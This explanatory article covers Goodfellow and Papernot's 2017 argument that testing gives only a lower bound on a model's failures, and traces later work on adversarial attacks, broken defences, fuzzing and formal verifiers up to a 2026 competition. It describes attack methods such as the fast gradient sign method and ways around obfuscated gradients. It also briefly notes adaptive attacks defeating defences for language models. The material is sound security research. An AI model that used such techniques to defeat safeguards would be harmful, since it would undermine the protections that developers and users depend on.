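# Goodfellow and Papernot's 2017 post on testing and verifying machine learning, and what became of its questions

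## What did Goodfellow and Papernot argue in 2017?

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* is a blog post that the machine learning researchers Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot published on 14 June 2017. Its central claim is that testing cannot show that a model is secure. An engineer who attacks a model and finds n inputs on which it fails learns that at least n such inputs exist. To show that the model is secure, the engineer would need to guarantee that at most n exist. Goodfellow and Papernot expected that guarantee to come from formal proof, but they thought the tools for it were immature.

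The post is mainly about classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". Developers train it on a large collection of labelled pictures, then measure its accuracy on a test set of labelled pictures that they kept out of training.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) gave the example of a panda photograph that a classifier labelled a gibbon, with high confidence, after a small, calculated change to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method is one way to calculate such a change with little computation. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves every value in that direction by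 the same small amount ε: x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x)), where x is the original picture, x* the altered one and J the model's error.

Researchers usually confine the attacker to an Lp ball, the set of all inputs within a distance ε of the original. The distance is the straight-line distance in the space of pixel values when p = 2, and the largest change to any single value when p = ∞. Digital pictures commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value by up to 8 steps, about 3 per cent of the range, which is rarely enough to change what a person sees.

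Goodfellow, the inventor of generative adversarial networks (a way of training a model to produce realistic images), worked at OpenAI and Papernot was a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University when they started the cleverhans blog in December 2016. In their first post, *Breaking things is easy* (2016), they wrote that researchers knew many ways to attack machine learning models and very few ways to defend them. They meant the blog for ideas they considered too unfinished for academic publication, and for news of their software library, also called cleverhans, which researchers could use to measure how vulnerable a model is to adversarial examples. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but had learned to read the questioner's body language. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) compared the horse to learning algorithms, which often get the right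 answer for the wrong reason.

The panda came from the blog's second post, of February 2017, and the June post picks up where that one ended. In February Goodfellow and Papernot had looked at two defences. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Defensive distillation trains a second model on the probabilities that a first model outputs, which smooths the second model's responses. Both worked partly by "gradient masking", which hid the directions in which an attacker should push an input but left many of the errors in place. An attacker could train a substitute model and craft adversarial examples against it, and these often fooled the defended model too. Goodfellow and Papernot compared the situation to whack-a-mole. They blamed it on the lack of theoretical tools for describing what an attacker's search will find, and on the number of possible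 inputs. Their example of something better was differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits what a trained model can reveal about any one person's data, whatever the attacker knows or can do.

### Testing or verification, and on which inputs

Goodfellow and Papernot used "testing" to mean evaluating a system in several conditions and watching for defects. They used "verification" to mean giving a "compelling argument" that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of situations. This definition of verification is broad enough to include statistical guarantees as well as formal proofs.

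Whether testing or verifying a system, an engineer must also decide whether to cover only naturally occurring inputs, which resemble the training data, or also the strange inputs an attacker might send. Ordinary software is not always guaranteed to behave well on every input, and many compilers have undefined behaviour for some. The choice between testing and verification, combined with the choice of inputs, gives four cases.

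| | Natural inputs | Inputs an attacker crafts |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Accuracy on a test set: ordinary practice | Accuracy on a test set altered by known attacks |
| **Verification** | Statistical learning theory | Proof that no allowed change makes the model err: what security needs |

Statistical learning theory can guarantee that a model's error rate on new data is unlikely to exceed some threshold. Goodfellow and Papernot argued that this falls short because the guarantees are often so conservative that engineers do not use them, and because they typically apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. An attacker can choose inputs from outside that distribution.

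Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledged that the next step, testing on crafted inputs, was useful, because models in 2017 broke so easily that such tests were enough to expose their flaws. But an attacker can send inputs the tester never tried. A model that withstands the fast gradient sign method may still fail against slower attacks, such as those that search by numerical optimisation, or those that rank input values by their influence on the output and alter the most influential first.

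Suppose that an attack fools a classifier on 200 of 1,000 test pictures. At least 200 of the pictures are then vulnerable, but a better attack might raise the figure to 300 or 900. A proof that the classifier labels 600 of the pictures correctly under every allowed change would set an upper bound, since at most 400 could then be vulnerable. Goodfellow and Papernot quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark about ordinary software that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." They expected this limit of testing to matter more as defences improved, because tests would then find fewer failures and engineers would need another way to learn whether any remained.

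### Verification systems up to 2017

The verification systems available at the time tried to prove one kind of statement, that a classifier assigns the same class to every point in some neighbourhood of a chosen point x. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines this property precisely for the L-infinity norm, calling a network δ-locally-robust at x if it assigns the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ.

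Goodfellow and Papernot credited the first such system to Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who published it in 2010. It handled networks with a single hidden layer (a layer of units between input and output), and Pulina and Tacchella had demonstrated it on fewer than a dozen hidden units. They replaced the network's smooth, S-shaped activation functions with simpler constraints that a solver could check. This gave them an abstract network, built so that if it was safe, the real one was safe too. When the solver found a failure that occurred only in the abstract network, their program tightened the approximation and tried again.

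Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 case study was smaller than the post suggests, and it concerned a different property. According to a detailed reading on another blog, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), the network had three hidden units and 141 training examples, and it predicted the position of the end of a robot arm from six joint angles. Pulina and Tacchella proved that its output stayed within set limits, not that a class stayed constant. A 2011 follow-up seems to have come closer, with the property that inputs near a training example should give outputs near that example's output. According to Katz and colleagues, this line of work reached at most 20 hidden nodes.

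They also described a 2016 method that the post leaves out. Bastani and colleagues worked with ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Within a small enough neighbourhood of x, every ReLU's input stays on one side of zero, so the network is linear there and a standard linear-programming solver can search the neighbourhood for adversarial examples. The method does not cover larger neighbourhoods, where some ReLU inputs change sign.

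In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) aimed to verify modern image classifiers. They reduced the infinitely many images near a given picture to a finite set of points, searched that set exhaustively and carried the analysis through the network layer by layer, using a solver for combined logical and arithmetic constraints. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), they tested the method on handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

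The post describes the limitations that came with that scale. The system assumed, for instance, that only some of the hidden units matter for a given input, so it could miss an adversarial example that worked through one of the ignored units. Katz and colleagues also objected that it checked only a finite set of points, since a failure could lie between them. Huang and colleagues had claimed a guarantee only for a given region and a given family of manipulations.

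Reluplex, the newest system the post discusses, is efficient because it specialises in ReLU networks. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. These networks were an order of magnitude larger than those earlier methods could verify without simplifying assumptions, but still far smaller than an ImageNet classifier.

### Legal inputs and the "no free lunch" question

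Goodfellow and Papernot wanted more than tools that could handle larger networks. Even a perfect tool of this kind would prove that the predicted class stays constant around specific points, and they saw two limits to such a proof.

- Nobody can list all the points around which the output should stay constant, because nobody can imagine every natural input that the model will meet. A proof about the pictures in a test set leaves tomorrow's pictures uncovered.
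- The neighbourhoods are "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". Researchers use small Lp balls because people agree that everything inside a small enough ball belongs to one class. The true region of constant class is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that is hard to write down.

Goodfellow explained a year later why researchers tested only within these balls anyway. Checking a classifier on arbitrary pictures would mean paying people to label each one. Pictures in a small ball around a labelled original take the same label, so the evaluation can run automatically without that expense. He called this a "toy game" that was good for basic research but a poor model of real attacks.

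Goodfellow and Papernot concluded from these two limits that before anyone can verify a model, someone has to define its legal inputs, meaning all the inputs the model is supposed to classify correctly. This set is often much larger than a benchmark's test set. Researchers would then need efficient methods to guarantee correct predictions across the whole set. Goodfellow and Papernot warned that this may be especially hard because machine learning models already have trouble generalising to new inputs. As a fallback, they suggested partial verification with procedures closer to testing, and pointed to fuzzing, in which security engineers feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see what breaks it.

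Goodfellow and Papernot also raised the gloomier possibility that no verification system will ever exist, because no model will ever be both fully robust and accurate. They turned to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. It states that every classification algorithm has the same accuracy on new points when averaged over all possible datasets, because for each dataset in which a learned pattern continues, there is another in which it breaks.

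They asked whether a theorem like Wolpert's holds when a model is under attack. Wolpert's theorem does not carry over directly, because its average includes datasets in which a tiny change to an input alters its true class, while work on small perturbations assumes that the class stays the same. The question was therefore open. If predicting new points is inherently too hard statistically, the attacker has a lasting advantage. If instead the defender has an advantage over a broad set of problems, it would be possible to design algorithms with robustness guarantees and to verify them.

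For a first analysis, they cited *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). According to that paper, when an adversary can shift the data to increase a learner's errors, the learner does better with a richer hypothesis class, roughly a more flexible family of models. More flexible models usually need more data, so robustness and accuracy may conflict when data are scarce.

### A shared attack library

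The post ends by returning to testing, since verification was not ready. A researcher who proposes a defence, attacks it and sees high accuracy may have a strong defence or may have written a weak attack. The same uncertainty arises when someone tests a new attack on their own implementation of a known defence. To address this, Goodfellow and Papernot offered the cleverhans library, which gave everyone reference implementations of standard attacks and defences. They wrote that high accuracy against a cleverhans attack "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", and that published results are comparable if they come from the same version of the library and similar computing environments.

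In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) asked users to report the library's version number, the attacks they used and the attacks' settings. They also promised to raise the major version number whenever they fixed a bug that had affected benchmark results.

### The argument a year later

In July 2018, Goodfellow and Papernot, joined by Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University, published the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (2018) kept the core almost word for word: the definitions of testing and verification, the lower and upper bounds, the claim that verification was in its "infancy", and the "no free lunch" question.

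They revised some of the points around it, now crediting Huang and colleagues with the first system to prove that a class stays constant and no longer mentioning Pulina and Tacchella. Their complaint about Lp balls now focused on attackers. Even if a defender proves that a ball contains no adversarial examples, an attacker may find a change that preserves the true class but lies far outside the ball. They also claimed less for the cleverhans library, writing that high accuracy against one of its attacks showed only that the defence "overcomes this standard implementation of the attack", and that standardised testing is no substitute for rigorous verification. They dropped the call to define legal inputs and the suggestion of fuzzing.

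In his October keynote, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), Papernot again called for a shift from testing to verification. He observed that the set of valid inputs is often poorly defined, and that part of the reason for using machine learning is to find out what that set is.

### The claims of the 2017 post

1. Testing gives a lower bound on a model's failures, and security needs an upper bound.
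2. A security guarantee has to cover inputs that an attacker crafts.
3. Verification was immature in 2017, and the system that reached the largest networks relied on assumptions that ruled out an absolute guarantee.
4. Proofs about small Lp balls around known points leave out future inputs and only stand in for the true region of constant class.
5. Verification requires a definition of the legal inputs. If full proof is too hard, methods such as fuzzing may give partial verification.
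6. It is an open question whether a "no free lunch" theorem holds under attack, and the answer bears on whether attackers or defenders have the lasting advantage.
7. A shared library of attacks and defences makes test results conclusive and comparable.

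## What can testing show about a model under attack?

Goodfellow and Papernot's argument that tests give only a lower bound on failures holds even for a network small enough to check by hand. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

f(x) = 0.4 − ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the output must stay above zero. An engineer who tests the middle and both ends of the range sees nothing wrong, because f(−1), f(0) and f(1) all equal 0.4. But the first ReLU lowers the output from 0.4 at x = 0 to −0.1 at x = 0.5, and then the second, which has twice the weight, raises it again. The network fails on every input from 0.4 to 0.6, a tenth of the range.

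Random tests would probably have exposed this, since thirty random tests of the small network would hit a failing input about 96 per cent of the time. If a share p of all inputs fail, n random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. That probability is 0.05 when p is roughly 3/n, so an engineer who sees no failure in n random tests can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 3 in every n inputs fail.

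So testing can give an upper bound, but only on how often the model fails when inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution as the tests. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. A larger network, for example, might fail only when ten independent inputs all fall in a band like this one. It would then fail on 0.1^10 of random inputs, or one in ten billion, and a tester would need about 30 billion random tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding a failure. An attacker who knows the network could set all ten inputs to 0.5 and succeed on the first attempt.

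*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a failure. The paper recommends attacking a system even when no real attacker is expected, because a determined search that finds no failures is better evidence than random tests that find none.

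Testing amounts to proof when the tester can try every input in the set. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, by Pei, Wang and colleagues, describes VeriVis, a tool that does this for transformations such as rotating a picture by up to five degrees. The angle can take infinitely many values, but pixels have whole-number positions and colour values, so the rotations produce only a finite number of different pictures. For a picture of n pixels, n³ angles are enough to cover them all. The Lp balls of the 2017 post contain far too many pictures to try. Even for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, changing each pixel by at most one step produces at least 2^784 pictures.

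### A failure rate with both bounds

For larger sets of inputs, an upper bound has to come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove the property for a whole set at once. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on an annual competition for verifiers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results from both testing and verification for an image classifier called CNN-7. The results cover the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 2/255. A verifier called α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per picture to prove that no such change would make the classifier err.

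| Outcome | Pictures |
|---|---|
| The classifier errs on the unaltered picture | 1,646 |
| The classifier is right, but an allowed change makes it err | 1,092 |
| The verifier ran out of time | 658 |
| The verifier proved that no allowed change makes it err | 6,604 |

Ladner and colleagues report the accuracy, the number of proofs and the number of timeouts, and the 1,092 pictures are the remainder. They do not describe these pictures separately, but α,β-CROWN is a complete verifier, so given enough time it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. If it finished on a picture without a proof, it had therefore found a counterexample.

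The classifier therefore fails on at least 2,738 pictures (27.38 per cent) and at most 3,396 (33.96 per cent), depending on how many of the 658 undecided pictures are vulnerable. Researchers often state these bounds in terms of robust accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier labels correctly whatever allowed change an attacker makes. Here it is between 66.04 and 72.62 per cent. The lower figure is the certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which this robustness has been proved.

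The gap can be much wider. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) includes a classifier trained by the same method for the same pictures and the same limit of 2/255. It labelled 68.76 per cent of the pictures correctly under attack, but a fast, approximate proof method verified only 50.09 per cent. The attack result alone shows that at least 31 per cent of the pictures were vulnerable, but it cannot rule out that 49 per cent were.

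### Defences that passed their own tests

Most published defences come with an attack result but no proof. For such defences, Goodfellow and Papernot treated high accuracy against a cleverhans attack as conclusive, which conflicts with their own argument about tests. Using cleverhans's reference implementation reduces the risk that a researcher's attack code was faulty, but it can't rule out a better attack.

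Goodfellow and Papernot also claimed that an attack is strong if it makes a model with a cleverhans defence fail at a high rate. This claim is easier to support than the matching one about defences, at least for the one defence tested, because every failure the attack finds is real.

Within a year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) provided evidence of how far such tests could mislead. It examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of the gradient masking that Goodfellow and Papernot had described in February 2017.

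The small network above has the same weakness. Its output is flat for all x below zero, so an attack that starts at −0.5 and follows the slope never moves, although the failing inputs are less than one unit away.

Athalye and colleagues found three causes and a way around each.

- Some defences clean up the picture with a step that has no usable gradient. The cleaned picture is close to the original, so the attacker can run the step as normal but ignore it when calculating the gradient.
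- Some add randomness to the picture or the network. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some run such a long computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker searches only among pictures that the computation would leave unchanged, and so can skip it.

With these methods they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's limits on the attacker. The six kept between 0 and 9 per cent accuracy when tested without the adversarial training that some of the papers had added, and the seventh kept 55 per cent. The other two papers used adversarial training. One of these defences, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict the paper's claims.

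Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for spotting a flawed attack. An attack that takes many small steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step, and an attacker who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't. Random search should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. If the attacker may change the picture without limit, the attack should always succeed. If a test breaks one of these rules, the attack's failure is weak evidence that the defence works.

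Goodfellow and Papernot co-wrote a 2019 evaluation guide with Carlini and six others that sets a much stricter standard than the cleverhans claim. The guide states that running existing attacks with their default settings "is not sufficient", even if they are the best available, because researchers developed and tuned them against earlier defences. It calls for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence.

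The guide advises that a defence paper begin with a threat model that states what the attacker wants, what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Without one, nobody can show that the defence fails to do what its authors claim. The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defence may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but only if the secret is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Anyone who then attacks the defence has to keep to the stated limits too. An attack that fools the model with larger changes than the threat model allows may be informative, but it doesn't refute the paper's claims.

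Researchers largely took up the call for adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences whose authors had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from recent leading conferences and broke them all. For most, they reduced accuracy to that of a model without the defence.

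Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Many researchers had tested their own defence by reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had given the attack a poor objective, so even maximising it perfectly might not have produced an adversarial example. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the ones in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the researchers behind every defence, and all who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

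They chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many defences fail in general. It does show that passing its designers' own careful tests and then peer review is weak evidence that a defence can't be broken. Nasr and colleagues reported the same pattern for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where defences that had looked strong in their original evaluations failed against adaptive attacks.

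### A standard minimum test

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. A standard automatic attack can still catch many weak defences with little effort, and Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020).

The usual test at the time was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and moves the picture back inside the Lp ball whenever it leaves. Croce and Hein traced many misleading results to PGD's fixed step size, which the tester has to choose and which strongly affects the outcome, and to cross-entropy, the usual measure of the model's error. If a model multiplies all its class scores by a large constant, its decisions stay the same, but its confidence comes so close to 100 per cent that the computer rounds the gradient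 to zero. On one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls, and one of these uses an error measure that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. The tester has no settings to adjust, so a poor choice of settings can't accidentally weaken the attack.

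Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 per cent. They offered it as a "minimal test" for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, adopted AutoAttack as its standard evaluation.

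This achieves part of what Goodfellow and Papernot wanted from cleverhans, since results from the same fixed attacks are comparable. But the results are still upper limits on robust accuracy, and a defence that happens to thwart all four attacks would score higher than its true robust accuracy. VNN-COMP 2026 included SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which the designers had hidden counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. It is meant to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof, but it also confirms that a standard attack can miss a failure that is known to exist.

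### Fuzzing and neuron coverage

Goodfellow and Papernot's other suggestion for testing was fuzzing. Fuzzers for ordinary software often measure coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests have run, and keep inputs that reach new parts of the code. Pei and colleagues point out that statement coverage is useless for a neural network because any single input runs every statement.

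Their tool DeepXplore (2017) replaced it with neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates above a threshold. The reasoning was that units respond to features of the input, so a test set that activates more units exercises more of the network's decision logic. DeepXplore picks a unit that no test has activated and uses the gradient to calculate an input change that would activate it. It then adjusts the change to make it realistic. A change that represents brighter light, for example, must raise every pixel value by the same amount.

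DeepXplore compares several networks built for the same task and takes disagreement between them as a sign that the new input has exposed an error, so no person has to label the input. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) note in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that this method misses errors shared by all the networks.

Goodfellow and Augustus Odena followed up the idea in TensorFuzz (2018). Their fuzzer makes random changes to inputs and keeps the changed inputs that produce network activity unlike any it has already recorded. According to Marijan and Gotlieb, it outperformed random testing.

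Full neuron coverage is a weak sign of safety. In the small network at the start of this section, the single test x = 1 activates both ReLUs, so coverage is 100 per cent. The output is 0.4, and the test misses the failure. Marijan and Gotlieb cite a 2018 finding by Sun, Huang and Kroening that in practice, too, it is easy to build a test set with full coverage for a network that simple adversarial examples still fool.

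Other critics asked whether raising coverage helps at all. Dong and colleagues compared 100 networks in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and found little connection between coverage and robustness. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues found that increasing coverage produced test sets that revealed fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural.

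Some researchers responded by designing better criteria. Sun and colleagues proposed measuring how units in one layer affect units in the next. Yuan, Pang and Wang, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2023), proposed a criterion based on the distribution of a whole layer's outputs. A richer criterion may guide the search better, but a test set that satisfies it still contains only a finite number of inputs.

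Recent work has also made fuzzing much faster. The fuzzer in Zhang and Sui's *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) alters and tests many pictures at once on a graphics processor. They compared it with their own version of the older method, which handles one picture at a time.

| Networks | Method | Neuron coverage | Inputs per second | Failing inputs found |
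|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | One at a time | 100% | 79.6 | 19,229 |
| | Batch | 100% | 417.9 | 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | One at a time | 57.19% | 15.2 | 14,562 |
| | Batch | 64.07% | 524.0 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | One at a time | 59.04% | 10.9 | 16,890 |
| | Batch | 70.04% | 430.7 | 25,274 |

Both methods reached full coverage on the traffic-sign networks, so coverage could not distinguish them, even though one found almost four times as many failing inputs as the other. Zhang and Sui attribute that difference mainly to speed. In practice, their fuzzer is close to a very fast adversarial attack. It still uses neuron coverage to guide the search, but it gives ten times as much weight to finding a failure as to activating a new unit, and about half of its changes to pictures come from gradient attacks.

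The counts of failing inputs are also little help in working out what share of pictures is vulnerable, the figure a security estimate needs. A single vulnerable picture can yield thousands of failing variants. The 75,208 failing inputs for traffic signs all come from at most 45 combinations of a network, a picture and a set of allowed changes.

Zhang and Sui write that fuzzing finds counterexamples quickly but "cannot certify safety", and they present it as a complement to verification. Their fuzzer is part of ACT, a platform that also tries to prove properties. They entered ACT in VNN-COMP 2026.

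## How does formal verification work, and how large a network can it handle?

A ReLU is off when it outputs zero and on when it passes its input through unchanged. Once a verifier fixes which ReLUs are on, the network is linear, and a linear-programming solver can check the property quickly.

Suppose an engineer repairs the small network from the previous section by raising its constant from 0.4 to 0.6:

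g(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5)

Two ReLUs give four on-off combinations, and three can occur. For x from −1 to 0, both are off and the output is 0.6. From 0 to 0.5, only the first is on, and the output falls from 0.6 to 0.1. From 0.5 to 1, both are on, and the output rises back to 0.6. The output never drops below 0.1, so the repaired network stays above zero on every input.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, or about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Katz and colleagues proved that the general verification problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but every known method for deciding whether one exists can take exponentially long in the worst case.

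The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each clause of a puzzle lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. If a, b and c represent these conditions, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when the clause is satisfied and 0 when it isn't. The sum of these values is the number of satisfied clauses. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether this sum can reach the total number of clauses could solve every such puzzle quickly. Solving these puzzles is a standard example of an NP-complete problem.

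### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Reluplex, the 2017 verifier that Katz and colleagues built, is designed to avoid most of the combinations by delaying the choice of whether each ReLU is on or off. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Each ReLU gets two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first these don't have to fit the ReLU function. Reluplex looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, including the constraint that the property fails. Then it picks a ReLU whose input and output don't fit the function, corrects one of them and repairs any linear constraint that this violates.

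Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a ReLU only after correcting that ReLU five times. It also tightens the limits on each variable as it runs, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign doesn't need a split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle whether each of the others was on or off.

Their test case was ACAS Xu, the prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Its 45 networks take five measurements (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and score five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The networks together take up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Earlier certification work had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters.

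The quickest check, on a very small neighbourhood of one input, took a second. Larger neighbourhoods took up to four hours, and checking one property of a single network took 50 hours. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table. Reluplex ran out of time trying to prove that another network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

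### Bound propagation, then branch and bound

Most of the leading verifiers now begin with bounds that are quick to compute, and split the problem into cases only if those bounds are too loose. The simplest method passes intervals through the network. In the repaired network, x lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. This gives a lower bound on the output of 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4. The true minimum is 0.1, and the bound falls well below it because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, although both depend on the same x. The first outputs 1 only at x = 1, where the second outputs 0.5.

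CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of x by replacing each ReLU with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2. ReLU(x − 0.5) never falls below the line a(x − 0.5), for any slope a from 0 to 1. Putting both lines into the formula gives

g(x) ≥ 0.1 − a + (2a − 0.5)x

CROWN picks the slope by a fixed rule. Here the rule gives a = 0 and a lower bound of −0.4, no better than the interval bound. α-CROWN searches for better slopes by gradient ascent. The best slope here is a = 0.25, which cancels the x term and raises the lower bound to −0.15.

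A bound of −0.15 neither proves the property nor shows that it fails, so the verifier has to branch on the first ReLU. If the first ReLU is off, x is at most 0, the second ReLU is also off, and the output is 0.6. If the first is on, x lies between 0 and 1, and using a slope of 0.5 for the second gives a lower bound of 0.1 on the output. The output is above zero in both cases, which proves the property without splitting on the second ReLU. With the old constant of 0.4, the lower bound with the first ReLU on would have been −0.1, and running the network at x = 0.5 would have confirmed that the property fails.

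In this example, the split cut the input range in two. In a deeper network, "this ReLU is on" is a condition on a value inside the network, and no simple range of inputs matches it. β-CROWN builds such conditions into the linear bounds, with an adjustable weight for each split. A graphics processor can then bound many branches at once without running a linear-programming solver on each one.

Bound propagation alone is sound but not complete, since it may leave a true property undecided. Adding branch and bound makes it complete, but the running time can double with every extra split. Verifiers that scale to large networks therefore usually give up completeness, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out.

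### The 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN, which combines these methods, won VNN-COMP 2026 with 2,344 points. Vibecheck came second with 2,279, well ahead of PyRAT with 1,814. According to Ladner and colleagues, the team behind Vibecheck created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It mostly combines known techniques, though its branch-and-bound solver may be new.

All three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check, including the strong-turn property that Reluplex had failed to decide. Some of the gain came from better hardware, since these tools ran on machines with graphics processors, but α,β-CROWN finished many of the checks in only about two seconds each.

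The results of α,β-CROWN on six sets of problems show how little the number of parameters reveals about difficulty.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
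| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, has over ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But some of its 18 properties let the attacker change only one pixel, while others allow changes across the whole image. Each proof covers only the changes its property allows, so it doesn't show that VGG-16 is robust to larger ones.

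The vision transformers are much smaller, with two or three layers, and the attacker could change each colour value by at most 1/255. α,β-CROWN still left 77 of 200 cases undecided. Transformers multiply computed values together and pass them through functions more complicated than a ReLU, which makes good linear bounds harder to find.

The percentages understate how often α,β-CROWN succeeds on ordinary pictures, because the designers had removed the cases that CROWN could prove easily. The remaining CIFAR-100 cases tested branching almost entirely. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN without any branching, found all 33 counterexamples there but did not prove any cases.

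### Language models

The largest language models have a trillion parameters or more, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. Memory is one obstacle to verifying models that large. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard bound propagation has to hold a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single processor. They adapted two techniques that developers use to spread the training of large models over several processors.

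More memory does not tighten the bounds, though, and loose bounds grow looser with every layer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to avoid this problem for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. They asked whether its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same when an attacker slightly changes the numbers that represent the input text. Their method approximates a whole stack of layers with one linear function around the original input, then adds a margin for the approximation's error.

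They report that the predicted token stayed ahead of the rest of the top 20 candidates for 45 of 50 texts. It stayed ahead of the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for 20 of the 50.

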